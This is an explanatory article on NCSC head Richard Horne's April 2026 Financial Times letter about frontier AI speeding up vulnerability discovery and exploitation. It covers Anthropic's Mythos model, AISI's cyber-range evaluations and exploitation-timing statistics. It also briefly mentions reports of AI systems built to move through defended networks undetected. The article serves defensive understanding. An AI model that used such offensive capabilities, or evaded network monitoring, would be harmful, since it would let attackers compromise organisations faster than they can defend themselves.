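# Richard Horne's April 2026 letter to the Financial Times on AI and cyber security

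## What is the letter, and why was it written in April 2026?

In April 2026 Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote a letter to the Financial Times about what advanced artificial intelligence means for cyber security. It appeared mid-month, at the same time as an open letter from two government ministers to British business leaders. Horne argued that AI is making weaknesses in computer systems quicker and cheaper to find and exploit, and that organisations need to raise their basic level of protection.

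### Horne and the NCSC

The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is the British government's technical authority on cyber security. Horne took charge of it in October 2024, and by April 2026 he had been telling company leaders for some time that their defences were too weak. In his first major speech, in December 2024, he described a "clearly widening gap" between the threats facing the country and its defences, according to Silicon UK's *UK Underestimates Threat Of Cyber-Attacks, Says NCSC Head* (2024). His examples had little to do with AI. They included attacks on the British Library and on Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, and Horne (2024), in *NCSC Annual Review launch 2024*, also pointed to hackers linked to the Chinese state who had broken into American telecoms networks. In October 2025 he wrote to the chief executives and chairs of British organisations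 to press for more involvement by boards, according to the consultancy Thomas Murray's *UK Government Warns Businesses on Growing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

Much of the NCSC's work consists of free advice, from checklists for small firms to the Cyber Assessment Framework, a detailed standard for large organisations. It also helps victims of serious attacks and runs Early Warning, a free service that alerts organisations to signs of an attack on their systems. In the year to the end of August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and gave support in 337 of them, and Early Warning notified 8,500 organisations of suspected break-ins, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Eighty of the 337 counted as nationally significant. In a speech on 22 April, Horne gave a rate of about four a week, according to The Straits Times' *UK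 must brace itself for rise in state-backed cyberattacks, security chief says*. That would come to roughly 200 a year, so either the rate fell steeply or the two figures count different things.

The NCSC has no power to make most companies follow its advice. In a 2024 speech, Horne complained that too few organisations had put into practice the guidance it had published since its foundation. Any compulsion comes from regulators and covers particular industries. A week after the ministers' letter, Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to the "operators of essential services" that it oversees. It told them to assess the risks from the newest AI models in line with their existing security duties, and said that it expected them to follow relevant NCSC advice. Furniture makers and restaurant chains have no equivalent regulator checking their defences against NCSC guidance.

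When Horne wrote, Parliament was considering the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a narrow measure that ministers intended to strengthen protections for critical services such as hospitals and the energy system. The bill moved slowly, and ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* reports that it was still with the House of Lords in October. For companies in general, the government offered a Cyber Resilience Pledge, which The Straits Times describes as voluntary. Horne's agency relies mostly on persuasion, so a letter to a newspaper suited it.

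### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

The danger Horne described begins with a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that an attacker can use. For example, a website's search box may insert whatever a visitor types into a command for the site's database. If the programmer forgot to keep the visitor's text separate from the command, the site has a vulnerability, because a visitor can type a fragment of a command instead of a search term and the database will run it.

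An exploit is the code or method that takes advantage of the flaw. Here it is a line of text that makes the database, for example, return every customer's password or create an administrator's account for the attacker. A patch is an update from the software's maker that removes the flaw. This one changes a few lines of code so that the database treats everything in the search box as plain text. Once the site's owner installs the patch, the attacker's line of text has no effect.

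Drupal, a system many organisations use to build their websites, had a flaw of this kind in 2014. The kind is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to send commands to databases. Drupal's developers disclosed the flaw on 15 October. On 29 October Drupal's security team warned that attackers had moved very fast, and that the owners of any site still without the patch should assume someone had already broken in. eWeek's *Cyber-Attackers Speeding Up Exploits of Known Software Flaws* describes the episode.

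Once a patch is published, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, so owners need to install the patch before attackers use it. Attackers broke into many Drupal sites before the owners had patched them, long before AI could help with such attacks. A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so an owner who installs it late has to search the system as well.

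Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models affect the race because they can read code, look for flaws in it and write programs that exploit them. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models*, issued on 15 April 2026, warns that they can reportedly cut the time for finding vulnerabilities and building exploits from months to hours. If that is right, defenders have more patches to install and less time for each.

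Many organisations already have a backlog of repairs and upgrades they have put off for years, known as "technical debt". In the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026), published on 1 May, Ollie Whitehouse, the centre's chief technology officer, attributed this backlog to a habit of putting short-term gains ahead of resilient products. He warned that skilled people using AI were already showing that they could exploit it at scale.

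### The events of April 2026

Horne's letter makes much the same argument that Whitehouse made six months earlier. In October 2025, Whitehouse told a cyber security event in London that the most under-appreciated AI threat was a model that gets very good at "surfacing what our vulnerability truly is" when organisations lack the capacity to respond. The Independent's *AI will ‘pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit’* reported that he expected a "painful correction" for companies unable to use AI in their own defence, after which the country would be in a better position. The warning gained an audience in April because of a specific AI model.

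The American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on Tuesday 7 April, according to Knight (2026) in the corporate risk newsletter *Against the Clock*. Anthropic considered the model significantly better than earlier ones at finding vulnerabilities and decided not to release it publicly. It shared Mythos with a selected group of companies and organisations, according to Radio Royal's *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats amid Anthropic's new Mythos*. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* describes Project Glasswing, part of this arrangement, as a head start that let some of the world's largest technology companies use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products before others learned to attack them.

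The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, was among those with access to Mythos. Within about a week it had judged the model more capable at cyber attack than any it had assessed before, although its test networks had no security staff or monitoring tools. By then the alarm had spread well beyond the technology industry. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned of possible systemic risks, while the security technologist Bruce Schneier cautioned that early claims about Mythos might overstate the immediate threat. Both reactions appear in The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*. On the evening of 14 April OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced an expansion of Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for giving vetted security specialists access to its models' hacking capabilities.

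The ministers' letter came out the next day, Wednesday 15 April, signed by Liz Kendall, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) explained why they were writing by naming Mythos, citing AISI's test of it, and treating OpenAI's announcement of the night before as evidence that the change went beyond a single company. Knight emphasises the speed of the response, with two ministers writing jointly to every business leader in the country eight days after a product was announced.

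Thomas Murray calls Horne's letter a "supporting letter" to the ministers' one, and the timing and shared theme suggest a coordinated release. The two letters differ in tone, however. In the passages that reporters quoted, Horne writes about AI in general and does not name Mythos, which fits an argument that the NCSC had been making since the previous autumn. The timing may also have been influenced by CYBERUK, the government's annual cyber security conference, which was a week away and where Horne was due to speak.

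Singapore's advisory and the British ministers' letter are both dated 15 April. The two governments are unlikely to have chosen the same date without a common prompt, and Mythos is the obvious candidate.

### What survives of the text

The UK government published the ministers' letter on its website on 15 April. The cover page of its *AI cyber threats* (2026) lists one later change, on 22 April, when officials added guidance to that page.

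Horne's letter is less well documented than the ministers' letter, and mostly through other people's quotations. techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, mentioned it on 16 April in *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) as a separate letter that coincided with the ministers' one. The trade news site IT Security Guru quoted from it the same day in *UK Government Sound Alarm Over AI Security Risk* (2026). Only Thomas Murray gives a date, writing that Horne "sent" the letter on 15 April, which leaves open whether the newspaper published it that day or the next. None of the three gives a headline.

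A piece under Horne's name also appeared on the NCSC's website, and most reports of the argument draw on that version. The Record quoted it as a "companion blog post" to the ministers' letter, which places it on or very close to 15 April. A copy of the NCSC's feed of new publications also suggests that the piece came out before 17 April. The copy, which ends with NCSC's *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), covers 17 April to 15 May and does not include Horne's piece.

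Horne's piece is easy to confuse with *Why cyber defenders need to be ready for frontier AI*, an article that the NCSC published on 30 March, before Mythos was public. techUK links to that article in the same news item that mentions Horne's letter. It is probably also the article that AISI introduced in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a joint work with the NCSC on how defenders can use AI to harden their systems and detect threats. A news aggregator adds to the confusion because its copy of the March article has the summary lines of other NCSC posts under the title. One is advice to organisations to "raise their security baselines", the minimum protections they keep in place at all times, as AI accelerates the discovery of vulnerabilities. techUK used almost the same words to sum up Horne's letter, so the line probably belongs to Horne's web piece.

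It is uncertain whether the newspaper letter and the web piece are the same text, but their wording suggests that they are closely related. IT Security Guru treats them as one, describing a new NCSC analysis "published as a letter" in the Financial Times. The letter, as Thomas Murray quotes it, says AI makes it "easier, faster and cheaper" to discover and exploit weaknesses. Digital Watch's summary of the web piece, *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*, uses the same three adjectives in the same order. Both also refer to "reducing unnecessary exposure to attack" and include a sentence about the confidence that Cyber Essentials, the government-backed certificate for basic security, gives organisations and their customers.

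That overlap suggests that both versions came from a single draft. Their wording may still differ, since newspapers often shorten the letters they print and no account of either version states that they are identical. A sentence from the NCSC's website is therefore good evidence of what Horne thought in mid-April 2026, but weaker evidence of the exact words Financial Times readers saw.

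## What does Horne argue about AI and cyber security?

In Digital Watch's summary of the NCSC web version, which is the fullest, Horne makes five main claims. Frontier AI makes it easier, faster and cheaper to find and exploit vulnerabilities. In the long run that could be good for security, if software companies use AI to fix their products. Before then, AI will expose organisations that have neglected their defences. The pressure to install patches quickly will grow. Organisations should therefore raise their security baselines now. Some of these claims are observations and others are forecasts, and the final recommendation follows only if several further assumptions hold.

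### Cheaper discovery and the long-run benefit

Horne's opening claim is part observation and part forecast. Digital Watch reports it in the future tense, as a result of coming advances in frontier models. At the CYBERUK conference a week later, Horne used the present tense, saying that frontier AI "is rapidly enabling discovery and exploitation of existing vulnerabilities at scale", according to ADS's *UK urged to take AI cyber threats seriously*. His agency, the NCSC, had already made a similar forecast in its assessment of AI's effect on the threat up to 2027. It judged that AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities, which would mean more attacks on systems whose owners had not updated them.

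By April 2026, AI had uncovered critical flaws that human experts and automated tools had missed for more than two decades, Jarvis told CYBERUK, according to the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026). This is good evidence that models can find flaws, but weaker evidence that criminals were already exploiting them at scale. Horne's sentence at CYBERUK does not distinguish between the two claims.

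"Easier", "faster" and "cheaper" also have different consequences. If attacks take less skill, more people can carry them out. If they take less time, defenders have fewer days to install a patch before someone uses the flaw, which is the basis of Horne's warning about patching. His warning about neglected organisations rests mainly on cost, because cheaper attacks make smaller targets profitable. A gang that has to spend £20,000 of an expert's time on each break-in will ignore a firm that could pay a ransom of only £10,000, but the firm becomes worth attacking if the cost falls to £500.

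AI that can find software flaws for attackers to exploit can also help the software's maker fix them. In a line of the web version quoted by The Record, Horne wrote that this "can ultimately be a good thing for our cyber security". That depends on suppliers using AI to find and fix weaknesses throughout a product's life, from its design to updates issued years after its sale. They also have to find the flaws before attackers do, and their customers have to install the fixes. Horne saw a further benefit that depends less on suppliers, since organisations can use AI themselves to detect and respond to attacks.

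Horne's interest in suppliers predates the letter. In a keynote at the RSAC Conference in San Francisco, he spoke of a "fundamental issue with the quality of technology we use", according to Security on Screen's *NCSC*. The subject was "vibe coding", the practice of having AI generate software. Horne warned that AI-written code could spread vulnerabilities if no human reviewed it, but he thought well-trained tools could write programs more secure from the start. The long-run benefit he had in mind therefore includes more secure new software as well as repairs to existing software.

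Schneier (2024), in *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities*, had taken the same idea further. He argued that once AI can find vulnerabilities reliably, all old code will be vulnerable and all new code secure, and in time software vulnerabilities will disappear. Developers could run the tool before releasing a program, but this would not protect programs already in use. Schneier called this prediction a reasonable extrapolation, but said the technology was not remotely there yet. Because organisations run on old code that takes years to replace, a dangerous period could come before the good outcome.

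### The danger on the way

Horne predicts that during that period AI will increasingly be "exposing those organisations that have not taken appropriate steps" to protect themselves. Attackers have a timing advantage because they need only one flaw and one working exploit, while a repair is complete only when the supplier has written and tested a patch and every customer has installed it.

Horne's forecast that neglected organisations will suffer first holds only if attackers also choose their targets by how easy they are to attack. Criminals who want a ransom mostly do, because they can take money from any company. A foreign intelligence service that wants to get into a particular power company can't substitute an easier target. At CYBERUK, Horne said that crime such as ransomware was still the most common threat to the great majority of organisations, but that most of the nationally significant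 incidents came directly or indirectly from states, according to ITPro's *A ‘perfect storm’*. His forecast therefore fits ransom crime better than it fits the state attacks behind most of the nationally significant incidents.

Horne's argument also fits known flaws better than unknown ones. A patch protects only the organisations that have installed it. But if AI finds a flaw that the supplier doesn't know about, called a zero-day, careful and careless customers are all running the same faulty program. The careful ones probably have fewer systems open to the internet and a better chance of noticing an intruder, so their preparation still helps, but less than it does against known flaws. By December the agency was using broader language. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* states in its summary line that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk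 calculus for all organisations".

Horne distinguishes between organisations that have taken ordinary precautions and those that haven't. Whitehouse's October 2025 warning, as The Independent reported it, instead distinguished between "haves" who could use AI in their own defence and a "whole swathe" of the economy that could not. A small charity with up-to-date software and no AI tools would be fairly safe on Horne's account but in trouble on Whitehouse's. If Whitehouse is right, ordinary precautions won't be enough for everyone. Horne's version is more useful to a reader in a hurry, because they can act on it straight away.

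The forecast about patching follows from both the threat and the hope. Attackers will get faster, and at the same time suppliers who use AI to find flaws, as Horne wants, will issue more patches. Whitehouse developed this point two weeks after the letter. He expected a "forced correction" of technical debt in every type of software, from open-source programs to online services, and told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", or rush of updates, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*. At first, customers would have extra work to do as their software improved.

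If a company takes 14 days to install a patch and attackers need 30 days to turn the published patch into an exploit, the company has 16 days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, they have 13 days in which to break in, and this happens with every new patch unless the company speeds up. Horne described an even shorter timescale in an interview with Sky News, saying that the time for applying critical patches, once a matter of days, was "coming down to minutes". That would leave no time for a meeting about each update. In the same interview, he warned that AI would expose obsolete technology that its owners can't patch at all, and faster patching would not help those systems.

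### Why old advice might work against new technology

Horne recommends that organisations raise their security baselines. The forecasts alone don't establish this, because familiar protections might be useless if AI produced new kinds of attack. The recommendation also depends on the claim that AI mostly exploits weaknesses that organisations already have and know how to reduce.

Horne made that claim explicitly on 22 April, when he told Manthorpe (2026), in *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*, that the new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities". For that reason he did not consider AI a national security threat at present, though he called models such as Mythos "warning shots" and wanted organisations to act with "10 times urgency". According to ITPro, he described familiar weaknesses in his conference speech the same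 day: technology companies ship code with serious flaws, their customers patch too slowly or incompletely, and organisations fail to replace legacy technology (old systems that their makers no longer update or that nobody can update safely).

The distinction is between a new vulnerability and a new kind of attack. A model might find the search-box flaw described earlier in thousands of websites whose owners didn't know they had it, but the method would still be SQL injection, which programmers have known how to prevent for many years. Horne made the same point when he launched the NCSC's annual review in November, saying that people could now discover and exploit vulnerabilities "tolerated for far too long", according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review* (2026).

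Many organisations tolerated old flaws because an attacker was unlikely to spend weeks studying an obscure system in a small company. This was often a sensible risk, but AI can now do that work cheaply, which makes an attack more likely even without new techniques. States may also save a weakness for later use. In a lecture in June, Horne said that in a future conflict attackers would exploit many of the vulnerabilities that organisations tolerate today, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK CNI, NCSC Warns* (2026).

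Not everyone accepted that only the speed and scale had changed. techUK's response to the two letters described "a new attack surface emerging" that evolves as quickly as the models do. An attack surface is all the points where an outsider can reach an organisation's systems, so if techUK is right, companies will have to defend things that older checklists leave out. The Record described leaked Chinese technical documents about building AI systems that can move through defended networks undetected. Such systems, if built, would not need a new kind of vulnerability, but they would reduce the protection a well-run organisation gets from monitoring its own network.

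Even if Horne is right about the weaknesses, raising baselines now makes sense only if organisations can do it before the attacks arrive, and if inattention from their leaders is what has held them back. He evidently believed that it was, since Digital Watch reports his view that leaders and boards must champion the work because cyber risk is business risk. He was vaguer about timing. The reports of his piece contain no date or rate of change, though the ministers did supply one.

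### How the ministers' letter differs

Kendall and Jarvis write that for years the most serious attacks depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI models are now becoming able to do work that once took "rare expertise". Horne starts instead from the state of the defences. According to Digital Watch, he does say that attackers will need less skill, as well as less time and fewer resources. But most of his argument would stand even if the number of attackers never rose, because the same experts, working faster, could break into many more neglected organisations.

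The NCSC was more cautious than some commentators on the ministers' letter about how far AI reduces the skill an attack requires. IT Security Guru quotes an adviser at the security company Huntress who thought that "virtually anyone" with an advanced model could now replicate attacks that used to take specialist criminals, which goes further than the ministers did. Whitehouse's May post for the NCSC referred to AI in the hands of "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". The two official positions are compatible, because AI can lower the expertise an attack requires without removing the need for it. But the ministers' account suggests watching for many new attackers, while Whitehouse's suggests watching for existing attackers getting much more done.

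The ministers also cite AISI's assessment that frontier models' capabilities are doubling every four months, where previously they doubled every eight. At that rate they would grow eightfold in a year, rather than nearly threefold. Kendall and Jarvis don't explain what AISI measured, and attacks need not grow as fast as models' abilities in tests. But their figure, unlike Horne's "increasingly", gives readers a reason to plan for the next twelve months.

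The letters agree almost completely on what to do. The ministers say the right steps against AI-driven threats are the same ones "recommended for traditional cyber threats", and they blame most successful attacks on simple weaknesses such as outdated software and weak passwords. Horne makes the same point about existing weaknesses. Both letters also recommend Cyber Essentials and put the responsibility on boards. The main thing the ministers leave out is Horne's long-run hope that AI could leave software with fewer flaws. They end by promising that businesses which act now will be best placed to thrive.

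The difference partly reflects their different audiences. Kendall and Jarvis address business leaders in companies "of every size, in every sector", and point small firms to simpler tools than those for large firms. Ofcom then repeated their message to the essential services it regulates. A letter in the Financial Times reaches a narrower group of executives and investors, though security staff who use the NCSC's guidance could also read the web version. Horne also needs to reach the companies that make software, because the long-run benefit in his argument depends on them. The ministers' letter contains no request aimed specifically at them.

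## How strong is the evidence that the pace is accelerating?

The "pace" of AI in cyber security can mean how quickly AI models are getting better at hacking, how many vulnerabilities researchers find, or how soon attackers exploit a flaw after it becomes public. By late 2026 there was strong evidence that the models were improving quickly and that the number of published vulnerabilities was climbing steeply. The evidence that attackers were exploiting flaws sooner was mixed.

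Horne's argument depends mainly on how fast attackers move. A model that can break into a test network doesn't harm a company until criminals have something like it, and the same is true of a newly found flaw until someone exploits it. More discoveries mean more patches to install, which is the burden Whitehouse warned about, but slow organisations are running out of time only if attackers exploit the flaws before those patches are installed.

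### The NCSC's forecast of May 2025

The NCSC published its expectations almost a year before the letter, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, an intelligence assessment dated 7 May 2025. The assessment uses standard phrases to show how probable each judgement is. "Almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, a "realistic possibility" is 40% to just under 50%, "unlikely" is 25% to 35%, and a "remote chance" is 5% or less.

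The analysts thought AI would almost certainly make parts of a cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, so that attacks would become more frequent and intense. They judged it highly likely that the most significant development would be AI's help in finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation had already "shrunk to days", they wrote, and AI would almost certainly shorten it further. If defences did not improve, there was a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. The analysts thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by then, because skilled people would still need to take part.

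They also saw only a remote chance that everyone would have AI to defend themselves by 2027. They therefore thought it almost certain that there would be a "digital divide" between systems that kept pace with the threat and a large proportion that were more vulnerable. The "haves" that Whitehouse referred to in October 2025 are on the safe side of much the same divide.

The assessment predates Mythos by eleven months, so it was not a reaction to one company's announcement. It is harder to use as evidence of acceleration. The NCSC draws partly on classified intelligence and gives no data for "days", so outsiders cannot check the starting point. The 95% probability that the time will fall also covers a very small fall. One of the forecasts still held a year later. *UK Announces AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, the NCSC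 had not detected any attack by a fully autonomous AI system. That was before the attacks of autumn 2026.

### How fast the models are improving

The NCSC and AISI article of March 2026 followed a study in which AISI tested seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. AISI's *Cyber and Autonomous Systems* lists the study among its research. The main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

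Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer before Mythos, completed an average of 16 of the attack's 32 steps. Mythos averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The test network had no active defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

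The ministers' "doubling every four months" comes from a different set of tests. AISI gives models a collection of short hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then works out the longest tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time with a fixed amount of computing. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length models could manage was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The ministers' figure is a little faster, and implies eightfold growth in a year rather than nearly sixfold.

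The estimate is uncertain at the top end because only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos completed all six every time, so the tests were too easy to measure its full ability. The computing limit also lowers the models' scores, since they do better with a larger budget. Leaving out any single model released before Mythos still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

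Other researchers have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes the study. METR, a non-profit that measures how well models do software engineering, has results that imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for those tasks. AISI, Lyptus and METR used different tasks and all found doubling times of less than six months, so AISI's choice of tasks is unlikely to have produced the trend.

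Ciaran Martin, a professor at Oxford University's Blavatnik School of Government, accepted that AISI's results showed rapid progress but had limits. He told The Record that AI's hacking abilities were growing "even more rapidly than previously thought". He compared Mythos to a football striker who is brilliant against teams with no goalkeeper but has not yet faced one like Italy's Gianluigi Donnarumma. Martin saw this as a reason to improve defences during the "transfer window" that Anthropic had opened by restricting the model. His comparison also fits Horne's forecast about who would suffer first, because companies that don't monitor their networks are like the teams with no goalkeeper.

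Bruce Schneier was cautious about the early claims for Mythos, largely because earlier generations of AI tools had prompted similar warnings. But he thought the steady spread of easy-to-use hacking tools gave organisations good reason to reassess their defences. He therefore disagrees with Horne less than his caution suggests, since Horne's advice doesn't depend on Mythos itself being dangerous in April.

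The threat depends heavily on how quickly such abilities spread beyond the companies that Anthropic chose. One route is through "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best of them were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. If the shorter lag also applied to Mythos, attackers could have downloaded a comparable model between August and November 2026. April's test results were therefore a better guide to the threat that autumn than to the threat when Horne wrote.

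### How many vulnerabilities researchers find

Each publicly disclosed vulnerability normally gets a number in an international catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The number of new entries rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

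Some of the long-run growth has nothing to do with AI. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, according to the notes on the Zero Day Clock, a public website that tracks vulnerabilities and exploits. That is a less convincing explanation for a doubling in seven months. The catalogue also undercounts the flaws that AI finds, because cloud companies often repair those in their own services without requesting a number.

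Attackers use very few of these vulnerabilities. Google's researchers saw exploitation of only 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026. The security company VulnCheck, which has a broader list of exploited flaws, found that the number of published vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number newly known to be exploited grew by 10%. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the ratio of exploited to published flaws fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4%.

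Discovery has therefore accelerated much more than exploitation, which supports Whitehouse's prediction of a rush of patches. But for a company with a small IT team, part of the difficulty is working out which few of the thousands of new flaws someone will use against it.

### How soon attacks follow disclosure

The longest series on attackers' speed comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. In 2018–19 attackers took 63 days on average to exploit a disclosed flaw. The average fell to 44 days in 2020–21, 32 in 2021–22 and five in 2023. In 2024 attacks came an average of one day before disclosure, and in 2025 seven days before. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an essay from a venture capital firm, collects these figures.

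Mandiant's average can be negative because it includes zero-days, which attackers exploit before the supplier has a patch. If attackers exploit one flaw 20 days before its patch comes out and a second flaw six days after its patch, the average is minus seven days. Installing patches promptly can protect a customer from the second attack but not the first. The average is therefore a poor measure of how much time Horne's readers have to install a patch.

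The series is also a weak basis for blaming AI. Ezra and Zhang note that the average had gone below zero before AI agents existed, because state hackers and ransomware gangs were already attacking internet-facing equipment before the patches came out. Mandiant took a similar view, based on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Kutscher (2026) wrote in *M-Trends 2026* that the company did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that it traced the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures. Horne could agree about the failures, but most of the recorded fall in exploitation time happened without the technology he was writing about.

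Rapid7, another security company, measured the time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the list of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the American cyber security agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure* reports that in 2025 the median fell from 8.5 days to five and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. But officials can add a flaw to the list long after the first attack, so faster listing could also have shortened these times, even if attackers were no faster.

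The most dramatic figure is the Zero Day Clock's average time to exploitation, which fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026). On the day the ministers' letter came out, Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) put it at under 20 hours, with a warning that the data might be less relevant than it looked.

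One likely problem is that the data for recent flaws leave out slow exploits that have not happened yet. Suppose that attackers always take one day to exploit half of the flaws they use and 400 days to exploit the other half. The average would be about 200 days for flaws disclosed in 2021 but one day for those disclosed in 2026, because only the one-day exploits have happened so far. If the Clock groups flaws by year of disclosure, as its charts appear to do, this effect explains some of the sharp fall it shows. Tom's Hardware notes that all the exploited flaws of 2026 were exploited within six weeks, which is roughly what the effect would produce.

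VulnCheck offers the best counter-evidence. It counted about 200 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. It described early exploitation as "holding steady rather than accelerating", though it warned that evidence of attacks often surfaces late.

The share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication rose from 23.6% in 2024 to 28.96% in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) presented this rise as evidence of faster attacks, but the share fell to 23.43% in the first half of 2026, according to the magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Over the same period the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days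 to 80. The median is so long because VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have only recently started exploiting. The fall in the median supports Horne, although 80 days is much longer than the "minutes" he mentioned to Sky News.

Google's figures extend two months later and look worse for defenders. Its researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose from 10.5 to 18, while the average for zero-days rose only from eight to 11, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). Subtracting the zero-days leaves the flaws that attackers first exploited after disclosure, which rose from about two and a half a month in 2025 to about seven a month in 2026. Prompt patching works against these flaws, so their growth is the closest match in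 the data to Horne's warning.

Google's researchers suggested, as a possible cause, that attackers were using AI to compare patches with the old code and build exploits quickly, which may be easier than discovering new flaws. They offered no direct proof of this, and they cautioned that with such small numbers a single hacking campaign, or one supplier's schedule of disclosures, can change the monthly count. In one of their cases, an AI research agent had discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, but this does not show that attackers used AI to exploit it. One group exploited the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within a week.

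Schneier's emphasis had changed by then. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) relays a programmer's account of using AI agents to find an undisclosed flaw from only a rough idea of what it concerned. The programmer could have exploited it well before the public patch. This is one person's experience with open-source software, whose developers often discuss a fix before releasing it. But it suggests that the period of danger may begin with a rumour, before the starting point used in any of the statistics.

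None of these series counts victims. A flaw appears once in VulnCheck's or Google's totals whether attackers used it against one company or 10,000. If AI mainly lets the same gangs attack many more organisations through the same flaws, as Horne's point about cost implies, these counts could stay level while the damage grows. VulnCheck's steady figures are therefore good evidence against a sudden jump in early exploitation, but weak evidence against Horne's forecast that more neglected organisations will suffer.

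### What a shorter time means for one firm

The table extends the earlier example of a firm that installs every patch after 14 days. It adds an exploit that takes five days, a firm that patches faster, and one that patches more slowly. The numbers are illustrative.

| Firm installs the patch after | Days exposed if exploit takes 30 days | Days exposed if exploit takes 5 days | Days exposed if exploit takes 1 day |
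|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 14 days | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| 43 days | 13 | 38 | 42 |

The three-day row matches a deadline that CISA set for American federal agencies in June 2026. The deadline covers flaws in internet-facing systems that attackers are already exploiting and can exploit automatically. Ryan Dewhurst, who runs a company that tracks exploited flaws, called three days "ambitious" in Help Net Security's *200 new CVEs a day and no realistic way to patch them* (2026), because finding out which systems an organisation has and who owns them can take a long time.

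Many organisations are much closer to the bottom row. The median time to finish installing a patch rose from 32 days to 43, according to Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, cited in The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*. A firm that takes 43 days to patch a flaw is exposed even if attackers need a month to exploit it.

For a firm that takes 14 days to patch, most of the harm comes from the fall in the time attackers take to exploit a flaw, from 30 days to five. If Mandiant's averages are roughly right, that fall had happened by 2023. A further fall to one day would add four days of exposure per flaw. Growth in the number of flaws that attackers use can matter more. If attackers use ten flaws a year and exploit each after five days, the firm's exposures add up to 90 days. Exploiting them after one day would raise the total to 130 days, while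 using twice as many flaws, still after five days, would raise it to 180.

Attacks can begin within a day of a flaw's publication. VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free medical records system, after publishing a batch of flaws in it on 8 November 2026, and the first attacks arrived the next day. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports more than 1,000 attacks over the following 23 days, all from 12 internet addresses. None of the OpenEMR flaws was on CISA's list, so a clinic that relied on the list to decide when to patch would have had no warning.

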